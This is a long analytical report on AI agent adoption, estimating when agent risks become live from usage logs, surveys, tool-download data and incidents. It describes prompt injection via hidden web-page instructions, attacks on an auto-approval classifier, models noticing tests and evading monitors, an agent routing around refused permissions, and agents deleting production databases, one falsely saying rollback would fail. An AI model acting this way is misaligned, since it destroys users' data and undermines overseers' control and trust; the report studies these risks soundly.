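# What the adoption of AI agents implies for when their risks arrive

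## What does it mean for a risk from AI agents to arrive?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, usually many in a row towards a goal. A chatbot produces text for a person to act on, while an agent can run code, change a file, send a message or move money itself. Developers build most current agents around a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, and connect it to email accounts, web browsers, databases or payment systems. How soon agents cause serious harm depends on what the models can do, but also on how many people run agents, what those people connect them to and how closely they watch them.

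The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, notes that there is no consensus on how to define an AI agent. It instead describes features that agents commonly share: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, applies a more precise test, whether the system runs in a loop.

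### The loop, and three things that shape it

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon. The model receives the request along with a list of available tools. It cannot open the inbox directly, so it writes a command to search for the invitation. A surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, runs the search and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes a command to check the calendar, reads the result, and moves a meeting that clashes. It emails the organisers and buys a flight in the same way. Reid and colleagues describe the cycle as plan, act, observe, repeat. Everything the agent reads, including text that strangers wrote, becomes input for its next step.

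Permissions are the accounts, data and actions that an agent is technically able to use. Here they cover the inbox, the calendar, a browser and a payment card. Without the card, the agent can recommend a flight but cannot buy one, however capable the model is. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) divides tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. A tool that controls a whole browser or computer greatly widens permissions, because the agent can then do most of what a person at that keyboard could. Permissions can also be broader than anyone intended. In May, CISA (2026), the US cyber-defence agency, and five partner agencies issued guidance on agents whose list of new risks included privilege escalation, in which an agent or an attacker gains access beyond what the owner granted.

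Autonomy is how far an agent acts without human direction or approval. With the same permissions, the Lisbon agent could ask its user before every step, ask only before paying, or act without asking at all, a setting called auto-approve. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by the user's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that runs all day unwatched has high autonomy even if all it can do is call a calculator.

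Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank agents on one scale, from a model with no effect on a program's flow to a model that writes and runs new code. They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control. That seems right, but the scale is too coarse for questions of timing. Read literally, its top level includes both a coding agent whose user approves every command and one that works unattended all night.

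An agent's action is irreversible when nobody can undo its effects with reasonable effort or expense. If the agent moves the wrong meeting, the traveller can move it back. An email to the organisers is harder to take back (IMDA uses much the same pair of examples), and the money spent on a non-refundable ticket can't be recovered. Reversibility determines what kind of supervision works. Checking the log each evening is enough for calendar changes, but only approval beforehand helps with the ticket. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks for the ingredients of a Japanese cheesecake and discovers, too late for a refund, that the agent has bought a plane ticket to Japan.

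### Misuse, accident and loss of oversight

Misuse is the deliberate use of an agent to do harm. For example, a fraudster might give an agent the same email and payment tools and have it write to thousands of strangers, answer their replies and collect the money. An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as when the agent misreads the invitation and buys a ticket for the wrong week. Loss of oversight occurs when agents act and the people responsible cannot see, correct or stop them in time. For example, a firm might run so many travel-booking agents, at such speed, that its staff approve requests without reading them and learn of a series of bad payments after the money has left.

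In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a database entry. For example, a hotel's page might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, telling any agent to forward the traveller's inbox to an outside address. The model receives both the user's request and the page as text, and it may follow the attacker's instruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls such attacks particularly difficult to defend against, because they arrive in content that neither the user nor the developer controls. Stein points out that an attack can succeed only if the deployment lets the agent read untrusted material and gives it tools to act on the instruction. Prompt injection counts as misuse because somebody intends the harm, but to the victim it looks like an accident,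 and most of the remedies are those for accidents.

Loss of oversight is also broader than the "loss of control" that dominates much writing on AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves that term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, based on evidence from before December 2025, and models have advanced a good deal since. Loss of oversight can last only an afternoon, and the model need not have a hostile goal. The volume and speed of agents' actions are enough to cause it. IMDA warns that people who must approve these actions continuously develop alert fatigue and begin to trust the machine by default. When a model pursues a goal its developers did not intend, the result is an accident if its owner notices and stops it, and a loss of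 oversight if the model conceals what it is doing or gets around its monitors.

### Three different dates

People who disagree about when a risk arrives often have different events in mind. The capability date is when a model first becomes able to cause the harm. The deployment date is when someone sets up an agent with the tools and access to cause the harm and too little supervision to prevent it. The observation date is when someone first sees the harm happen and recognises it.

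Developers and testing institutes work harder to establish the capability date than the other dates, but their tests can overstate or understate a system's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release often overstates how useful a system is on messy real tasks. It also reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

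Deployment usually has no single date. In a harmless example from Stein, an unofficial tool connecting agents to Google Calendar appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made one to its Claude app in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August. Enthusiasts could therefore let an agent move their meetings eight months before ChatGPT users had a built-in way to do so. Companies take longer still because their risk and compliance staff have to approve an agent, whereas consumers, as Reid and colleagues observe, can approve their own use.

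Even after deployment, people may use only part of what a model can do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares a test result with usage data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found that a model could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only about one turn in a thousand ran longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledged that the first figure measures task difficulty in human hours, while the second measures how long the model runs. But the conditions also differed. METR's test was idealised, with no human interaction and no consequences, whereas in Claude Code users interrupt and the agent stops to ask questions.

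The date when a harm is first observed depends on whether and when someone checks for it. A traveller whose agent bought the wrong ticket will see the mistake on a card statement within weeks, but a company whose agent leaked a customer file may never find out. The first observed case therefore comes later than the first actual case, and much later when the harm is hard to notice.

What matters for preparation lies between deployment and observation. A risk is live when some real use meets every necessary condition, so that harm can occur at a rate that matters. There are five conditions:

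- The model is capable of the harmful act.
- The agent has the access and tools to carry it out.
- Somebody has a motive, or the agent makes an error.
- Supervision is too weak to catch the act in time.
- There is enough use for the other four to coincide.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. The fifth condition, volume, is the easiest to forget. Reid and colleagues distinguish a risk factor from a failure, and note that an organisation can have a risk factor and still deploy successfully. Many badly supervised agents will never hurt anyone, but if there are enough of them, some will.

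### Counting expected events

The arithmetic behind that last point is short. Divide users into groups, because some run far greater risks than others. For each group, take the amount of activity in some period, N, and the probability of harm per unit of activity, p. A unit might be a session, a single use of a tool or an hour of an agent's running time. Multiply the two, and add up the groups:

λ = N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + … + Nₖpₖ

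Here λ (lambda) is the expected number of harmful events in the period. The chance of at least one is

P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−λ)

The second line follows from the first. If each unit of activity independently has probability p of causing harm, the chance that none of the N units causes harm is (1 − p)^N, which is close to exp(−Np) when p is small. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the exact product to calculate what it calls aggregate risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. These queries produce one harmful output a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

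Here is an invented example of the effect on timing, in which the agent's underlying model never changes. Suppose travellers use the Lisbon agent for 200,000 trips a month, and each trip carries a one-in-a-million chance of a ruinous purchase. Then λ is 0.2 a month, the chance of at least one case in any given month is 18%, and the average wait for the first one is five months. If use grows tenfold, λ rises to 2, the monthly chance rises to 86%, and the average wait falls to about two weeks. If users then switch off an approval step that had been catching nine bad purchases in ten, the expected number rises to 20 a month.

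We can split p into the chance that the agent attempts something harmful and the chance that nobody stops it. Both depend on the unit over which we measure p. Shavit and colleagues warn that rare errors compound over long sequences of actions. An agent that makes an error once in a thousand steps will make at least one error in 63% of thousand-step tasks. If people hand over longer tasks, harm per session rises even if the number of sessions and the quality of the model stay the same.

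The formula assumes that events are independent, but harms from agents can be linked. Many agents run on the same few models, so one flaw or bad update can affect thousands of deployments at once, as both Stein and Reid and colleagues stress. Criminals also link events by repeating tricks that work. The formula's expected number of events is still correct, because averages add up whether or not events are linked, but its second line no longer holds. When harms cluster, a month with no harm is more likely than the formula gives, and the bad months are much worse.

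It also assumes that the probabilities are known, which they rarely are. Jones and colleagues note that test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Zero failures in 1,000 trials is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about three in a thousand, which would mean 600 failures across 200,000 trips. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B, an older model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when asked once. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues showed that extrapolating from small tests can help. Their forecasts of misuse risk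 at 90,000 samples, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. However, their simulated adversaries did not adapt to failure as real ones do. The alternative is to count actual incidents against actual use, which is also difficult.

Finally, λ measures how often events happen, not how severe they are, so severity has to be added separately, either as a multiplier on each term or by calculating the sum for each grade of harm. IMDA lists autonomy and task complexity among the factors that raise likelihood, and access to sensitive data and irreversibility among those that raise severity. Access to external systems is on both lists because it exposes the agent to attack and also extends the damage. How high a rate must be to matter also depends on severity. For example, one disabled hospital network a year is a national emergency, while one wrong plane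 ticket a day across a whole country is a customer-service problem.

The observed pace and pattern of agent use reveal part of what determines when misuse, accidents and loss of oversight become live risks. Capability tests provide evidence about whether a model can perform a harmful act and how often it errs under test conditions. They don't measure how many people run the agent, which accounts they connect to it, or whether anyone reads the approval request before clicking. Adoption data cover these things, so they inform the activity term and the supervision half of p, though they can't show what next year's model will be able to do. Where a model already has the ability to cause harm, when the risk becomes live depends on quantities that can be measured only from records of real use.

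## How much access and freedom do people give their agents?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, is the most detailed public record of how people run agents. It draws on two sources because neither could answer every question. One is Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. It covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably join separate requests into one agent's session, so the researchers could count only tool calls, meaning single uses of a tool by an agent. The other is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish, but almost everyone who uses it is writing software.

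The researchers drew 998,481 tool calls at random from the API and had Claude read each one in context. Claude rated the risk of each call from 1 to 10, where 1 means a mistake would have no consequences and 10 means it could do substantial harm. Claude also used a 1-to-10 scale to rate how independently the agent seemed to be acting. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores. They set no fixed criteria for each level, so the scores are better for ranking actions than for judging any single action.

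Most clusters of calls scored low on risk. Fetching patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. The riskiest cluster on Anthropic's list involved planting hidden code to steal access keys and scored 6.0 for risk. Anthropic thinks many of those calls were security tests. It also could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades went through.

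About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, looked irreversible. Apparent human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users, who supervise less closely, may set more of the hard tasks.

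The researchers timed turns in Claude Code, each running from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell slightly, while the number of users doubled.

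At that time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. The agent also stopped to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it.

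We know the direction of some errors in these figures, but not their size. When Anthropic's staff checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The figures for human involvement are therefore upper bounds on the involvement recorded in the logs. They don't count any later review by a customer's employees in systems that Anthropic cannot see. Sampling by tool call also gives extra weight to jobs with many steps, and software engineering made up nearly half the sample.

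Two gaps matter more for timing. Anthropic excluded clusters with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous practice confined to a handful of users would not appear in the data. The data also cover only one provider.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded from these data that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It argues that if the models' ability had been the limit, the longest turns should have lengthened abruptly with each new release. They lengthened steadily instead, which suggests that people were gradually trusting the agent with more, or giving it bigger jobs. Anthropic also reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Comparing METR's five-hour estimate with the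 longest turns also suggests an overhang.

The smooth curve is reasonable evidence, but people take up new models over weeks and the user base was changing quickly, either of which could blur a jump. The staff figures are weaker evidence because Anthropic released better models during those same months, which alone would bring more success and fewer interventions. As for METR's estimate, few people would leave an agent alone on tasks it fails half the time, so part of the overhang is ordinary prudence.

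Still, the gap seems to have persisted, and may have widened. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted 55 minutes, when METR's estimate had reached 12 hours. The estimate was about 13 times as long as the turn, compared with about 7 times in Anthropic's study. The units don't match and the users differ, so this is only a rough sign that the freedom people give agents is growing more slowly than the agents' abilities.

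OpenAI's records show a similar split between ordinary and heavy users of Codex, its agent for coding and other work (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026, *The Shift to Agentic AI*). In one week of June 2026, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents running at once. But the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since January. Among the most active 1% of individual users, daily running time rose by about half over the period studied.

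An overhang can also close quickly without a new model. A user can remove an approval step in seconds, and a company can remove it for most of its customers in a week by changing its product's default settings.

### What later data add

Anthropic's later releases address some of the same questions with different measures. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. A prompt typically led to 12 actions when the user seemed to know the subject well, compared with five for novices. The study excluded non-interactive use, in which nobody is present to interrupt, though Anthropic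 says this makes up a substantial share of activity.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that by June, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission prompts. Nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice gives the agent nearly the same freedom. The share of people with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

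We cannot treat these figures as a continuation of February's, because bypass mode and "full auto-approve" may not cover the same settings. But they show that counting approval prompts understates how much freedom people have given their agents. A session can look supervised because prompts still appear, even though a rule written months ago lets most commands through.

Independent data on interruptions is less encouraging than Anthropic's own. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and that the rate held steady over time. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, far less often than Anthropic had reported. Users did object afterwards, with roughly 46% of their prompts correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Both samples are unusual,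 since one covers developers who publish their logs and the other covers a single company's customers.

### What people say they allow

Surveys can capture things that logs miss, such as why someone refused a request or whether they read it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115, mostly recruited through professional contacts and online communities. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 98% were relatively willing to give an agent read-only access. About 62% would never give it sensitive data, 59% would never give it email or other personal information, and 56% would never give it administrator rights. Fewer, about 23%, would never let it delete things, while 69% were less likely to allow deletion but did not rule it out.

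They were less strict about reading the requests. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third admitted they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. After one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals.

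A larger survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), distinguished between checking an agent's code and checking its actions. A command can delete a database or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code can miss harmful actions. The survey covered 203 developers, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific, in August and September. About 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

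Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without a close look. Of these developers, 70% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use explains little of it. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. Differences between people explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy developers gave agents, while differences between activities explained 2%. A forecaster using the sum set out earlier would therefore do better to group users by habit than by task.

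METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked what permissions they gave AI systems, how they reviewed the work, and whether an AI had ever taken a harmful action and tried to hide it. METR published its findings on productivity but wrote that it had lacked the capacity to analyse the answers to these questions. Only about 2% of the people it recruited by email responded. METR also warns against taking self-reports at face value. In its 2025 experiment, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points.

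Companies that sell security products have run most of the surveys of whole organisations. The best-known survey on credentials comes from 1Password, which makes a password manager. According to Waxell's *AI Agents Touch 2x Approved Data* (2026), about a quarter of developers in that survey wrote credentials directly into their code, where an agent can pick them up. About 47% of respondents had seen an agent do something unintended after following instructions buried in a web page, document, email or tool output. Respondents can report only the cases they noticed, and they may mistake an ordinary error for an attack.

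JumpCloud, which sells software for managing staff accounts and devices, asked organisations about their rules. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports that the share requiring human review before high-risk actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months, while the share allowing such actions with no human involved rose from 11% to 26%. Both 1Password and JumpCloud profit if customers worry about these things, and a written rule doesn't show what employees do. But if the figures are even roughly right, the change is large for half a year.

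Surveys and logs differ most on how closely people review agents' requests. Nearly half of the practitioners in Salerno's study said they read requests carefully, yet Claude Code's users approved 97% of them. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which shows that they do look closely at some things. The two kinds of evidence also conflict on access limits. A majority of practitioners said they would never give an agent sensitive data, but an agent that can run Python without restriction can usually open any file its user can. Many people probably have settings that contradict their firm principles about access.

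Other figures seem to conflict only because they count different things, such as people and turns. About 69% of practitioners said they interrupt or redirect agents at work, while interruptions occurred in 5% to 9% of turns.

### Eroding oversight, or a different kind?

People may be auto-approving more because they find supervision tedious and are giving it up, or because they are replacing approval of each step with watching and stepping in. Anthropic favours the second reading, mainly because experienced users auto-approve more and also interrupt more. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also supports it, describing how software developers spread oversight over many activities, from configuring the agent to checking its work. Someone who confines an agent to one folder, questions its plan and then reads the result may be supervising it better than someone who clicks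 "yes" at every step.

If people were only changing how they supervise agents, though, those who grant more autonomy should compensate with closer review or other safeguards. Wu and colleagues looked for this and found no sign of it. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. In Salerno's survey, 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Similarly, in SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code rose from under 20% in February to over 50%, while the rate of interruptions stayed flat.

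In Anthropic's February data, people most often interrupted agents to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Wu's respondents most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and only about a third did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. So most interruptions are meant to get the task done properly, and they are weak evidence of whether anyone is watching for danger. Some harms also happen too fast for this kind of supervision. Half of all turns end within 45 seconds, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be interrupted once they are done.

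Manual approval was never much of a safeguard, which weakens the case that oversight is eroding. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers were working on someone else's project and had nothing of their own at stake, so real owners may do better. These artificial conditions less easily explain the decline over a session, because they were the same for everyone.

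I therefore think the second reading is right that people still direct the work and judge its results. But they supervised individual actions only lightly while the prompts were on, and most people who turned the prompts off have put little in their place.

### Handing approval to a machine

Product developers now offer software to fill that gap. Auto mode in Claude Code sends each tool call to a classifier, a separate automated check that blocks actions it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the individual and small-team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. Users who had already set a different default could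 keep it.

The auto-approve rate is therefore a much weaker indicator of trust than it was. Until August, it reflected a choice users made as they gained experience. Now beginners who never open the settings also run on auto-approve, so a further rise may reveal nothing about trust. The products also give people little middle ground. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that they tended to offer either frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that users could barely inspect or adjust.

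The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. If that carried over to real use, the share of dangerous commands getting through would fall from 86% to 11%, roughly a factor of eight. Agents would have to attempt eight times as many dangerous commands to cancel the gain. That would be a large increase, but an agent that never waits for approval can run overnight and attempt more commands. People in bypass mode would not benefit, because they have no classifier.

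Anthropic also reports data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because a model graded the harm, the data came only from accounts that had agreed to share it, and users chose their own mode.

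Those results mostly concern an agent's own mistakes. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test deliberate attacks. In July, the company ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have led to something irreversible, such as stolen data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with OpenAI's automated reviewer, and 19.03% with full access. OpenAI had updated that reviewer by the time the results came out.

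None of the 720 attacks succeeded, which is a good result, but the true success rate could still be high enough to matter. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be about 0.4%. They were not independent, because the ten runs of each scenario mostly test the same trick. Counting each of the 72 scenarios once raises the bound to about 4%. Both calculations assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test.

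The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself. Even with permissions bypassed and no extra safeguards, the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. Trajectory Labs strengthened the test by keeping the scenarios from Anthropic, but it had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. A real attacker can study the current system and keep trying until something works. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that the classifier does better than tired humans but asked for more independent confirmation. Within three weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four runs out of five, as Crosley recounts in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

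A handful of runs can't establish how often such an attack would succeed in real use, but they do show that the true rate for a determined attacker is not close to zero. Tired people miss more dangerous commands than the classifier does, but they don't all miss the same one at the same time. Because so many users now rely on the same classifier, its failures can affect many of them at once.

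## Are agents moving from reversible tasks to high-consequence actions?

When an approval check misses a dangerous command, the damage depends on what the agent can reach. The broadest public evidence of what agents can reach comes from Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, who catalogued 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. An MCP server is a small program that packages one or more tools. A server for an email service might contain one tool that searches messages and another that sends them.

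### How the study worked

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned MCP servers and had at least one star, GitHub's version of a bookmark, and added servers from a public registry called Smithery. The search produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, discard anything that was only documentation or unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers. Five attributes describe how far each tool extends what an agent can do:

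- Direct impact: whether the tool is for perception (reading data), reasoning or action.
- Generality: whether it works inside one service, such as a cryptocurrency wallet, or opens up the whole web or a whole computer.
- Task domain: what kind of work it supports, and how much is at stake in that work.
- Geography: where people download it.
- AI co-authorship: whether a coding agent helped to write it.

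Claude also labelled the tools for direct impact, generality and task domain. People with postgraduate degrees in machine learning then labelled samples without seeing Claude's answers. Their labels matched Claude's 81% of the time on direct impact and 72% on generality.

To score the stakes, Stein used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Claude matched each tool to one of 12 broad areas of work, then to one of 400 narrower groups, and then to one of 18,796 specific tasks. Each task belongs to an occupation. In surveys for O*NET, people in these occupations rated how much their decisions usually affect other people, or their employer's reputation and money, which gives each occupation a score from 0 to 100. Stein treated scores below 50 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high.

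This method rates tools by job rather than by action. A tool that edits files gets roughly the rating of a systems administrator, whether the file is a draft memo or the settings of a hospital's main server. The matching is also approximate. Human checkers agreed with Claude on the broad area of work 78% of the time, and Stein regards the finer matches as less reliable.

Stein had no record of agents using the tools, so the study relies on downloads from NPM and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages. Download figures existed for 3,854 of the servers, which together held 42,498 tools.

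### More action, mostly in software

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the increase came from tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. These general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of action tools.

Software and IT accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools matched medium-stakes occupations, such as systems administration. Finance was the exception, with more action tools in its high-stakes occupations than the overall pattern predicted.

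The growth in total downloads matters more than the shift toward action tools. Monthly downloads rose roughly 175-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, from about 80,000 to 14 million, while the share of action tools only slightly more than doubled over the whole study period. Even if that share had stayed the same, people would have downloaded far more tools that can change things.

Downloads are a poor measure of use because they count installations, not the number of times an agent calls a tool. An automated system that installs the same package on every new virtual machine adds to the count each time, while a ready-made connector inside a chat app adds nothing. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. The figures also count each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. 13 servers account for 79% of the NPM downloads, so a few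 popular browser-control packages could produce much of the trend.

The study also counts reversible changes as actions. A developer can usually undo an agent's edit to a file, for example. Stein suggests that future studies sort actions by how reversible they are. On its own, the study is good evidence that agents are moving from reading to acting, but weaker evidence that they are moving towards irreversible actions.

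*The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) surveyed 1,048 people, mostly founders and engineers who build with AI. Among those using agents, 89% let them write data, up from 52% a year earlier. Agent use nearly doubled over the same period, so the share of all respondents with agents that can write data more than tripled. Amplify Partners, the investment firm that ran the survey, reports that most of these teams still require a human in the loop.

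These respondents are unusually keen on AI, and different people answered each year. About 95% reported using agents, which Yaron thought seemed high. Write access also covers both an agent that updates a test record and one that changes a customer's balance, so we have to look at particular fields to find out which is growing.

### Payments and trading

The number of public MCP servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein graded them by how much of a payment an agent can complete. Some servers only let the agent look at invoices or past payments. Others let it create a payment link, which a person must open to pay. More powerful ones execute the payment through a company such as Stripe or PayPal, and the most powerful send money directly, typically in cryptocurrency.

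A server for Base, a blockchain network, is an example of the last kind. Its owner supplies the wallet's private key during setup, and the agent can then send funds without anyone else's approval. No bank can reverse the transfer. Stein cites cases in which criminals have already manipulated agents into handing over cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Another server lets an agent execute trades on the MetaTrader platform, though most of its downloads come from Cyprus, which suggests a fairly narrow group of users.

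The card companies moved later. *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Mastercard launched a service in June 2026 that lets agents complete transactions with each other. In October, *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) quoted Mastercard's head of product calling the sudden emergence of personal agents a "turning point" for shopping by agents. Mastercard has an obvious interest in that being true. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) found many consumers still wary of giving an agent the final say over a purchase.

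An agent can already spend money on its own if its owner gives it a funded wallet and the key. In ordinary shopping, the technical barriers are falling, but many buyers still want to confirm purchases themselves.

### Production software and databases

Programmers usually separate development, where they can break things safely, from production, the live system that customers depend on. Three accidents happened when agents could reach production from development.

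In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a company that sells tools for building software with AI, deleted data from a customer's production database. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told the customer, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. The agent could delete the data because it had permission to write to the production database while doing development work. Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

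The second accident happened inside Amazon in December 2025, and its cause is disputed. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, described a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system customers used. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon called the event brief and extremely limited. It affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon blamed "user error" and misconfigured access controls rather than AI.

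The two accounts are largely compatible, since the agent chose a destructive step, a person had given it too much access, and both were necessary for the outage. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon is right that a human with the same role could have done the same damage. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

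The best-documented case is PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups on 24 April 2026. The deletion took nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours, although that summary is AI-generated.

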